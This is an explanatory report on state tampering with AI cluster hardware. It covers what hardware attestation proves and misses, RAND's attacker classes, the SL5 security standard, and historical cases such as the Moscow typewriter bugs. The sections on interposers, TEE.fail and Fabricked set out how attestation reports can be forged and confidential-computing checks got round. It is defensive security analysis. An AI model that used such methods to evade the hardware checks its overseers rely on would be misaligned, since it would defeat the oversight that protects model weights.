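# State tampering with AI cluster hardware that attestation cannot detect: judging the risk and closing the gap

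## What hardware attestation proves and what it cannot see

AI companies train their most capable models on clusters, in which thousands of specialized computers in a data center work on a single task. Training produces a set of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A state might want to copy the weights, or to make a rival's training run go wrong without the rival noticing. For either purpose, it could tamper with the hardware using an implant, which is a part secretly added to equipment or secretly altered to serve an attacker.

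The usual technical check on hardware is attestation, a signed report that proves a device's identity and shows which firmware and configuration it measured at boot. Firmware is the low-level software that a chip runs before, and underneath, any operating system. Attestation works well against altered firmware, but it was not designed to reveal an extra chip on a circuit board. This makes possible attestation-blind tampering, a physical change to hardware that leaves every attested identity and measurement as expected.

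### Inside a training cluster

Most of the arithmetic in a cluster happens in accelerators, chips built for the large matrix calculations of machine learning and usually sold as graphics processors (GPUs). Servers commonly hold eight. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security features in Nvidia's accelerators, used a server of this type, with two ordinary 84-core AMD processors (CPUs) and eight Nvidia H100 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. PCIe connects the CPUs to the accelerators, the faster NVLink connects the accelerators to each other, and network cards, cables and switches connect the servers into a cluster.

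Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which operators restart the machine, update its firmware and read its sensors, even when the main processors are off. It is very privileged and easy to forget. Gu and colleagues list it among the interfaces an attacker could use to interfere with an accelerator's configuration.

Weights can be encrypted on a disk and while traveling over a network, but the accelerator has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Gu and colleagues therefore write that code and data must be in plaintext in the accelerator's memory at runtime. What else is exposed depends on the generation of the chip and on whether the operator has switched on confidential computing, a mode in which hardware shields a workload from the rest of the machine. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 in this mode encrypts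 traffic over PCIe but not its own memory or the NVLink traffic between accelerators, while the later Blackwell generation encrypts all three. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes encrypted PCIe and NVLink connections on Blackwell. The exposed region shrinks toward the inside of the accelerator package but does not disappear. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a set of draft requirements for AI data centers defending against the most capable states, calls for tamper protection around the cores and memory of accelerators.

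### From a fused key to a signed report

With secure boot, a machine checks the signature on each piece of firmware before running it and refuses to run anything unsigned. With measured boot, it records what it ran, and remote attestation lets an outside party examine that record. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) similarly distinguishes integrity checks enforced on the platform from checks by an external entity. An accelerator such as the H100 combines secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation.

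Attestation starts at the chip factory, where the manufacturer burns a secret key into fuses on the silicon. Gu and colleagues describe this Device Identity Key as unique to each accelerator, unchangeable, and readable only by one security processor inside the chip. Nvidia signs a matching certificate that ties the key to Nvidia's root of authority.

Each time the accelerator starts, it first runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite. That code verifies the next piece of firmware and hands control to it, and each piece does the same for the next. During this process the chip takes measurements, which are hashes of the firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes. The accelerator then combines its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key, the Attestation Key, so different firmware would produce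 a different key.

Servers do something similar with a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a small security chip on the motherboard. *Peacock* (2026) gives a clear account of its registers, which software can extend but cannot freely overwrite. If a register holds the value r and the next measurement is m, the new value is

r′ = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two values stand end to end. After three pieces of firmware the register holds H(H(H(r₀ ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). Suppose the second piece is hostile. The first piece measured it before running it, so m₂ is already in the register, and the hostile code would have to find some further input that brings the hash back to its expected value. With a sound hash function that is infeasible.

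The verifier, the party that wants assurance, then requests a report by sending the TPM a fresh random number. The TPM signs that number together with its register values, so that nobody can replay an old report from before the machine was compromised. The H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and is signed with the Attestation Key.

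The verifier must still validate the report. For an H100, it follows a chain of five certificates from the Attestation Key up to Nvidia's root, using its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has compromised the driver. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It then fetches signed lists of the expected ("golden") measurements for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the report record by record. If any record doesn't match, the accelerator fails.

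Attestation relies heavily on trust in the vendor. Nvidia publishes few specifications, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the process from driver code, patents, a conference talk and a post on a developer forum. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) divides what a passing report establishes into a proof that the hardware is legitimate and a proof of which software binary was loaded. Here, "legitimate" means only that somewhere in the machine is a chip holding a key its maker certified, and the paper leaves as an open problem how to prove legitimacy without a trusted manufacturer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates comparing firmware measurements with reference values from checking that a manufactured chip matches its claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor. Attestation compares the firmware measurements but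 doesn't check the chip or its design.

### The maker's signed list of parts

An accelerator's report covers only the accelerator. A server has hundreds of other parts, and its maker can sign an inventory of some of them at the factory. The best public description of this method is by Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a practice guide from the US standards agency NIST (SP 1800-34). They built a working prototype with equipment from Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Seagate.

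The maker lists each machine's components, including models and serial numbers, and signs the list as a "platform certificate" that identifies the machine's TPM. The customer checks the list on delivery. Dell's tool for servers first verifies the signature and its chain up to Dell's root certificate, then challenges the management controller to prove that it holds the certificate's private key. If either check fails, the tool stops. Otherwise, it takes an inventory of the machine and compares it with the list. Intel's tool works similarly and reads components including the processor, motherboard, chassis, memory modules, drives and power supplies. An owner who legitimately replaces a part can issue a supplementary "delta" certificate, which keeps the machine's history intact.

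Each Seagate drive carries its own certificates, signs a challenge from the server, and returns a signed set of firmware hashes, so it can attest to its own firmware. Most parts in a server have nothing like this. A serial number is just data that a part returns when software queries it.

The prototype detected the changes its builders tested. When they gave Intel's tool another machine's parts list, validation failed as it should, and when they changed a test machine's virtual hardware, the monitoring system detected the change. HP's laptops locked themselves after someone removed the cover. These tests are modest, though. Diamond and colleagues note that theirs was not a red-team exercise, in which skilled people play the attacker, and the swaps they report concern listed parts. Their stated scope excludes any protection that the customer cannot verify electronically. Dell's tool flags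 when components "that are captured in the certificate" are swapped or removed. A component that was never on the list, and that does not respond when the tool takes its inventory, produces no mismatch.

### Changes that leave the report as it was

An attestation report depends on the keys in the attesting chips, the code and settings they measured, and the verifier's random number. An inventory depends on what parts reply when software queries them. A part that has no identity, answers no queries and changes no measured code affects neither. An attacker can therefore add one without forging anything or breaking any cryptography, and the verifier will receive the same report as before, correctly signed by genuine chips.

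Physical changes of this type come in four kinds, and they differ in how near they come to being visible.

Someone might add a small chip or radio to a circuit board, or hide one inside a power supply. An inventory scan may list the part if it registers as an ordinary PCIe device, but will not find it if it only listens or transmits. Even a registered device can cause harm that attestation does not address. For example, *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design that uses TPM reports instead of intrusive anti-cheating software for games, treats both malicious PCIe devices with direct memory access and eavesdropping on the motherboard's buses as out of scope.

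**Altered boards or cables.** The inventory identifies a motherboard by maker, model and serial number, which stay the same if someone reroutes a trace or substitutes a component. It typically doesn't list ordinary cables. Boot measurements don't detect these changes either, because boards and cables run none of the code that those measurements hash.

An **interposer** is a device placed on the connection between two genuine components, where it can read or change the signals. Both components still pass attestation because they are genuine. What the interposer gains depends on whether they encrypt their traffic, so the details of that encryption matter more than the attestation. Nvidia's confidential computing assumes that an attacker can watch and manipulate PCIe, and it encrypts the contents of commands between processor and accelerator. But Gu and colleagues found that most of the accompanying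 metadata on the channel to the accelerator's control processor was in plaintext. An attacker could follow the status of commands, and might reorder, repeat or drop them. Traffic on the H100's NVLink is not encrypted at all. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large models, treats the H100 hardware as trusted and puts interposers on memory buses and physically swapped GPUs out of scope.

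**Changes inside a chip.** An attacker with influence over design or manufacture could put hostile circuits into the same silicon that holds the keys. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) warns that untrusted manufacturing can compromise the root of trust, the component on which all later checks rely. It covers processors assembled from several smaller dies, where a central security die also has limited visibility of what the other dies do. A finished chip is much harder to attack. Opening a modern accelerator package to probe its internal connections has a high chance of destroying it, which is one reason Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks. This somewhat reduces the risk in warehouses and repair shops, but not at the chip factory. Finding hostile circuits after manufacture is also difficult.

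In all four cases, the verifier gets an accurate but irrelevant report. Research in 2025 showed that an interposer can also make the report untrustworthy.

### TEE.fail

Chipmakers use the term trusted execution environment (TEE) for a shielded area that keeps code and data safe from the rest of the machine. Intel sells two versions, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one, SEV-SNP. All three encrypt data in main memory and support attestation. Nvidia's confidential computing mode requires the GPU to be paired with a processor that has a TEE.

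In October 2025 academic researchers disclosed an attack on all of these products. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, which the researchers built for under $1,000 from second-hand supplies. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The device sits between memory and processor and records encrypted traffic. Intel and AMD encrypt memory in a way that turns identical data at the same address into identical ciphertext, so the researchers could deduce secret keys from the repetitions.

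The researchers took Intel machines with the best possible trust status and extracted the key that authenticates attestation reports. With that key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports describing protections that were not there. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a recent feature meant to hide the ciphertext. They did not need to attack the Nvidia accelerator directly. After subverting the processor's attestation, they presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and ran workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's check. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes their explanation that protected virtual machines on the processor serve as the trust anchor for Nvidia's scheme. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code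 verification in the newer Blackwell generation still rely on the processor's TEE.

The attacker must have physical access to the server and run a modified operating system kernel on it. Intel and AMD both exclude attacks that need such access from what their products are meant to protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (October 28, 2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned, and maintains the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer for another attack that needs access to the motherboard. A later software fix is also unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated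 that a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) cannot change the encryption engine, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a remedy requires new hardware.

The vendors had a defensible reason for this, since they built server TEEs for data centers, where the operator supplies the physical security. The researchers' most striking demonstrations concerned blockchain services that accept machines from strangers. An AI company owns its servers, so a spy service would have to get a device inside one and also control its kernel, which is much harder than what a hobbyist has to do with a server at home. *TEE Anchor* says that machines in tightly guarded locations resist these attacks better. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes what an attack would involve.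 Somebody has to get the equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, install it on a live system and retrieve the data, and each step involves people who may talk. The post says the attack itself takes about 15 minutes.

Guards only partly protect an AI cluster, because they can only stop tampering that happens inside the building they guard. They would admit a server that was altered before delivery if its paperwork was in order. Stolen keys also don't have to come from the machine under attack. An attacker can buy any fully trusted Intel processor, take it apart without time pressure, and use its key to sign false reports for any other. A verifier that accepts every valid Intel signature would accept those reports. Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers accept only processors on a list of individual units known to be in secure places.

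### What attestation is worth

Hostile firmware is easy to copy. Without secure boot and attestation, an attacker who gained control of an update server, or of the management controllers, could install it on thousands of machines overnight from another continent, leaving no physical device to find. Secure boot and attestation prevent most of this. An accelerator refuses unsigned firmware, an old or unexpected version shows up as a mismatch, and a counterfeit without a certified key cannot produce a report. An attacker who still wants to get in has to design a device, build it, and place it in particular machines through people who might get caught, and each copy is physical evidence. This is a large gain for the defender, and it requires little more once the hardware supports it.

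The gain holds only as long as the implementation is sound. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that gave a malicious cloud host full access to supposedly protected memory on AMD servers and could forge attestation reports. The attack needed no physical access and had a 100% success rate. Attestation also gives no protection against code that its designers did not choose to measure. The Ritual developer's post describes configuration tables that a cloud host passes to a protected machine, whose kernel executes them as code. On Google's cloud, these tables arrive through an interface that nobody measures. Attestation misses a hidden chip for the same reason, but a vendor can fix a gap in code measurement with an update.

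That post also distinguishes between shielding a workload, measuring and attesting what runs, and endorsing custody, meaning who controls the machine and whether anyone has tampered with it. Buyers tend to confuse the three. Processor makers supply the shielding and the attestation, but an endorsement of custody has to come from somewhere else. The post gives the example of Google's published firmware, which, when started on suitable hardware in a basement, yields an Intel attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data center.

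Residual risk is the risk that remains with attestation and the other measures in place. NIST's general definition, which Diamond and colleagues quote, makes risk a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. They also give an example of a company whose new servers turn out to contain counterfeit parts and malware. They put the chance of successful infiltration at 30% and the chance of an undetected compromise at 40%, rate the resulting risk as high, and arrive at a residual risk of 10% after the company demands better records of origin and changes supplier. These numbers are unreliable, since 30% of 40% is 12%, which is already below the 25% that the example sets as acceptable. The layout is still useful because it requires an estimate of how much each measure reduces the risk.

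For attestation, that estimate needs two parts. A machine with compromised firmware would very probably fail the check and a clean one would pass, so a pass is strong evidence against firmware tampering. Attestation-blind tampering, by definition, does not change how often a machine passes. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and even a perfect report does not change the probability that a server contains such tampering. If anything, good attestation should raise the share of physical tampering among the attacks a determined state still attempts, because it makes other attacks less effective.

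## Which attackers the security levels assume and what they require of hardware

The chance that a server contains an implant depends heavily on who might want to plant one. A criminal gang has little reason to alter a server when a stolen password would do, but a state may have the people, money and patience for it. The SL5 standard takes its name and the attacker it assumes from a scale that RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, devised to address the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop the class with the same number.

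### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines the classes by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for the insider, access to sensitive resources |
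| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including experts in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

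The same state can appear in both the OC4 and OC5 rows. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to them. An AI company therefore has to judge both which states might attack it and how high a priority it would be for them.

An attacker's budget is a poor guide to whether they could tamper with hardware. Even an amateur could afford the memory interposer in TEE.fail. Getting such a device into the right machine unnoticed is the expensive part, and a state may have already paid for much of that. RAND points out that an attacker with existing infrastructure can run one more operation for much less than it would cost to develop the capability from scratch.

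### How the experts scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Twelve came from government national security work and the information security industry, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four were independent AI experts who had worked at such organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. RAND also listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get at model weights. It included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

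The experts first estimated how feasible each attack was for each class, then commented on RAND's draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion. They are not averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND disregarded any claim that an attack was infeasible when known cases contradicted it.

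Each score from 1 to 5 represents the probability that a single operation succeeds: 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. An operation succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if other steps remain. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk.

RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security. But if an attack consists of defeating a particular defense, RAND assumes that the victim has that defense. These are RAND's scores for the vectors that matter most for tampering with hardware:

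| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack through services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Planting portable devices, such as USB sticks | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
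| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Digital access to networks isolated from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first row covers all "services and equipment", including accelerators, office printers, chat software, cloud accounts and the wiring in the walls, so it does not mean that a state has an 80% chance of getting an implant into an AI cluster. Most of RAND's ten examples concern software, stolen keys or online services. Only three involve a state that controlled or tampered with the supply of equipment, and RAND calls two of those alleged. The second row has a similar problem, because RAND's description includes compromised GPU hardware but all its examples are software. Crime syndicates score 4 in both rows, which is plausible for poisoned software packages but much less so for altered circuit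 boards.

The row on hardware security is more informative, because there the score assumes that the defense exists. It concerns devices built to resist physical attack, such as the modules that banks and certificate authorities use to hold keys. RAND thinks only large organizations that carry out physical attacks at scale are likely to develop the skill to break into them. An OC5 attacker still gets a 3, or roughly even odds, and an OC4 attacker a 2. Those are chances for one operation. If each operation succeeds with probability p and the operations are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

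1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 30%, the middle of the OC4 band, three independent operations would give a 66% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a design that defeats an attacker once may well do so again. But a state that can run more than 100 such operations a year can try several times.

Multiplying the numbers in the table does not give the probability of a whole hardware operation, because the scores describe single steps against a poorly defended company and the steps depend on each other. For example, an attacker who has corrupted a supplier may not need to enter the building.

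### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence and access to isolated networks. RAND attributes this partly to the lack of academic research on these methods and the small number of attackers who use them. The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. State tampering with hardware involves both a type of attack and a level of attacker on which they disagreed, so its scores are the least reliable in the table.

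RAND thinks it may have underestimated state attackers, because many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. RAND also mostly assumes a foreign attacker. A company whose own government might try to take its weights would have a much harder time protecting them, since that government can use state power on its own soil.

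Experts also disagreed about defenses. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's definition of SL5 reflects this doubt. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 but higher for a state (RAND counts eight in its text). They include evading access controls, penetrating hardware security, and side channels, which are signals such as power use or radio emissions that reveal what a device is doing. A company preparing only for criminals and disgruntled employees would have no reason to defend against any of them.

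### Theft, sabotage and the SL5 standard

RAND considers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, because weights embody the computing power, data and know-how that went into a model. It acknowledges that a model's integrity and availability also matter but leaves them out of scope, along with attacks such as poisoning the training data. It considers manipulation of a model only when that is a step toward stealing the weights.

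The scores are therefore only partly useful for judging sabotage. Getting a device into a server is equally hard whether it will copy weights or spoil calculations. But a saboteur does not have to get terabytes of data out, so some of the defenses that the higher levels rely on, such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave, may not stop them.

The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has wider aims. It is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a lab's research and software, the inputs and outputs of its models, and "covered models", the models that a company decides need SL5 protection. It adopts RAND's OC5 attacker almost unchanged. This attacker has about 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives either to acquire highly capable AI or to prevent rivals from acquiring it, and the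 second is a motive for sabotage.

The standard is a partial overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. Many of those controls leave details blank, such as how often to do something, and the overlay fills in some of those details for AI data centers. This version, 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

### Hardware requirements side by side

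RAND assigns a measure against a particular attack to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Supply-chain attacks on equipment score 2 for OC2, so SL2 already includes a review of suppliers' security. Penetrating hardware security scores above 1 only from OC4. RAND then adjusted the assignments with its experts, and it says the result is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The levels are cumulative, so an SL5 system also needs everything in the SL3 and SL4 columns. The RAND columns follow RAND's overview of each level, except for the monthly interval, which comes from its detailed description of SL3.

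| | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 | RAND SL5 | SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sourcing** | "Security-minded" hardware sourcing; supply chain as secure as the organization | No addition for hardware | Strong limits on providers, such as only in-house or extremely reliable ones | Inventory and continuous assessment of suppliers; several suppliers where feasible; contract terms that also bind subcontractors |
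| **Audit** | Frequent checks against a baseline system configuration | Source-code audit and validation of all hardware used on devices | Formal verification of key hardware components | Design specifications; developer tests, including checks on where components come from |
| **Inspection** | Routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices, for example monthly | Ongoing compromise assessment of devices with access | Routine, rigorous device inspections | Physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterward |
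| **Tamper protection** | None listed | Secure hardware for access; confidential computing | No addition listed | For accelerators with access to weights, wherever data is unencrypted; also during chip design and manufacture |
| **Acceptance tests** | None listed | None listed | None listed | Security features of a sample of accelerators |
| **Left open** | What makes sourcing "security-minded" | How to validate hardware | How often to inspect, and what to look for | Number of units, inspection interval, which components are critical, how to protect them against tampering |

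Few of the measures in the SL3 and SL4 columns would reveal an implant. A sweep of the premises should find a strange device on a shelf or plugged into a port, but is unlikely to find one inside a closed server. The baseline check at SL3 compares configurations, which do not change under tampering that attestation cannot detect. A source-code audit at SL4 can uncover a backdoor in the code that describes or controls a device, but not a part that someone soldered on later. Confidential computing at SL4 helps in another way, by encrypting some of the connections that an interposer might tap.

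RAND's SL5 comes closer, because its rigorous inspections could include looking inside machines. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, is valuable against mistakes and backdoors in the design, but it does not show that the factory built that design or that nobody altered the product in transit.

The limit on hardware providers is harder to apply to an AI cluster. Model developers increasingly design their own chips, as Guo and Tomlinson (2026) observe in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication. This removes one outside party from the most sensitive component. But a company that designs a chip usually has another company manufacture it, and buys memory, boards, power supplies and network equipment from many others, so "developed internally" can describe part of a server but hardly ever all of it.

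Thiergart and colleagues are most specific about accelerators. They call for tamper protection around the cores and memory of accelerators in a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network where machines have direct access to protected weights. A device that detects tampering might erase its secrets. They also ask chip companies to guard against tampering during design and manufacture.

Buyers cannot get all of this today, because vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Security features have to be designed in before manufacturing starts, so a company has to negotiate them with the vendor years in advance.

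For the rest of the hardware, the standard mostly refers readers to SP 800-161, NIST's general guidance on supply-chain risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid rewriting established advice, but it leaves the servers around the accelerators with much vaguer protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists hardware supply-chain attacks among neglected techniques and gives the examples of cables, cooling and power systems altered before installation. Each company decides whether these non-accelerator parts count as "critical hardware components" under the SL5 standard.

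To protect against a supplier that might be compromised, the standard requires each network link between facilities to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. If an attacker has tampered with one, the other still encrypts the data. Thiergart and colleagues require this only between facilities. A similar arrangement inside a cluster would be much harder, because accelerators from different makers cannot easily replace each other in the same training run.

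### Acceptance tests and inspections

Under the SL5 standard, a company assesses a sample of its accelerators before accepting them. Testers check that the accelerator's memory isolation keeps the host computer out, that its attestation produces valid proofs, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. These checks are sensible because the rest of the standard's design for accelerators depends on all three properties.

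An accelerator with an implant beside it could pass all three, because the chip itself is unchanged. The assessment also does not check whether the accelerator calculates correctly, so one that occasionally returned a wrong number without raising an error could pass too. This matters because integrity is one of the standard's aims.

A sample makes sense for this kind of test because a design flaw in a chip's memory isolation affects every chip of that model, so results from a few units apply to all of them. Sampling can miss targeted tampering, however. If an attacker alters only five servers in a shipment, the buyer can't detect it by testing the others.

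The underlying NIST control is broader. Its discussion describes assessments that look for evidence of tampering, using methods that include visual and X-ray inspection. Thiergart and colleagues limit their acceptance test to security features and put physical inspection under a separate control, SR-10. There they call for inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterward, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. This requirement is the most directly relevant to implants and one of the least complete.

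In its original form, SR-10 has blanks for which systems to inspect and whether to inspect them at random, at a set frequency or when something looks suspicious. The SL5 standard fills in none of these blanks exactly, and its general rule lets organizations choose their own values where it gives none. One company could therefore X-ray one server in a thousand and another could X-ray them all, and both could say they follow the standard.

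The chance of finding an altered server by inspection depends heavily on how many were altered. If k servers are altered and a company inspects a randomly chosen fraction f of all its servers, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered server is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With five altered servers among 10,000, inspecting 100 gives a chance of about 5%. Raising that to 95% would take about 4,500 inspections, even if inspectors recognize every implant they see.

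The standard also doesn't specify what inspectors should compare a server with. Inspectors can spot an extra part in an X-ray image only if they know which parts belong there, so they need good design documents or a reference sample, a unit they believe to be untampered. Thiergart and colleagues list open questions for each area of security, but both of their additional questions on the supply chain concern data, not hardware. It would be better to list the number of inspections and the basis for comparison as open questions too, because a company following the standard will face them almost immediately.

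### Newer guidance and the AI companies' position

The US government has begun to write its own guidance, but the first part leaves hardware tampering for later. NIST published this part, Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until late September. NIST developed it with its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation in response to the government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The draft divides a data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and compares each with its counterpart in a scientific supercomputer. It lists model theft and data poisoning among the major threats and has sections on threats to management controllers and boot firmware.

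Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the site, the building, power and cooling, personnel and the supply chain to a related initiative. Nearly all the measures that could stop tampering undetectable by attestation belong to the areas they leave out. For now, the SL5 standard, despite its blanks, is the better source for a company that wants public guidance on this threat.

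RAND has become more optimistic about SL5, at least for inference (running a model that has already been trained). In 2024 it wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that companies could build now with proven technologies. The proposed facilities have fixed software, limited connectivity, tightly restricted physical access, components with as few features as possible, and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

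The two positions are compatible because the newer design excludes much of an AI company's everyday work. Researchers who train models constantly change their code and move large amounts of data, and RAND acknowledges that the design's constraints limit general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The design is harder to apply to a training cluster with tens of thousands of accelerators.

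*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work beyond weights to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of them. This weakens the assumption, behind several SL4 and SL5 measures, that the thief has to move a very large file. An implant might leak a valuable idea even if it could never leak a whole set of weights.

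AI companies have shown interest in defending against states, but there is less evidence that they have committed to it. Their safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, match safeguards to how dangerous a model is. In 2024 RAND found that such policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues thanked OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former CISO from Google DeepMind for contributing to the SL5 standard. They added that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing the standard, and an employee's contribution does not commit the company.

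The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the standard, doesn't ask for such a commitment yet. Its goal is to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning that they could reach it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for the case it mainly has in mind, a lab close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues themselves cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its successor. If either is right, a lab could become a top-priority target before its SL5 facilities are ready, while still running on hardware bought under weaker rules.

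## What is publicly known of states tampering with equipment

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the kinds of attack for which there is the least public evidence. The public evidence of state tampering with equipment comes mainly from three operations: Soviet bugs in American typewriters, American interception of network equipment on its way to customers, and Israeli explosives in pagers and radios sold to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon. None involved an AI cluster. Bloomberg's reports of Chinese spy chips in servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro describe a much closer parallel, but the companies and government agencies concerned have rejected their central claim.

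### Typewriters in Moscow

From about 1976 to 1984, the Soviet Union collected text from typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the fullest account. Investigators found implants in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three in Leningrad. The electronics were hidden inside a metal bar that looked like an ordinary solid part. They sensed the movements of the typing mechanism and sent the results by radio to a nearby listening post.

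Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters on the way to the embassy. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do it in half an hour. The first altered machine was shipped in October 1976 and the last ones in January 1984. The Soviets used five versions of the design in that time. Maneki reports no sign that any American helped them.

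The Americans had chances to find the bugs much earlier. In 1978, inspectors discovered an antenna in the embassy's chimney, but nobody could work out what it was for. A technician examined typewriters that year, but he X-rayed only the motor and the parts around it because he assumed that a bug would draw on the machine's power supply. The implants of that period ran on batteries. Radio sweeps also failed, because much of the inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s, the implants transmitted in very short bursts on frequencies close to those of television stations, and the Soviets could turn them off remotely when inspectors were present.

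A tip finally led to the discovery. In 1983 a friendly government found a Soviet bug in a different type of equipment at its own embassy, and NSA sent analysts to study it. They concluded that taking equipment apart to inspect it would normally be useless unless the best-trained technicians did it. In February 1984 President Reagan approved GUNMAN, a project to replace the Moscow embassy's communications and information-processing equipment and examine the old machines in the United States.

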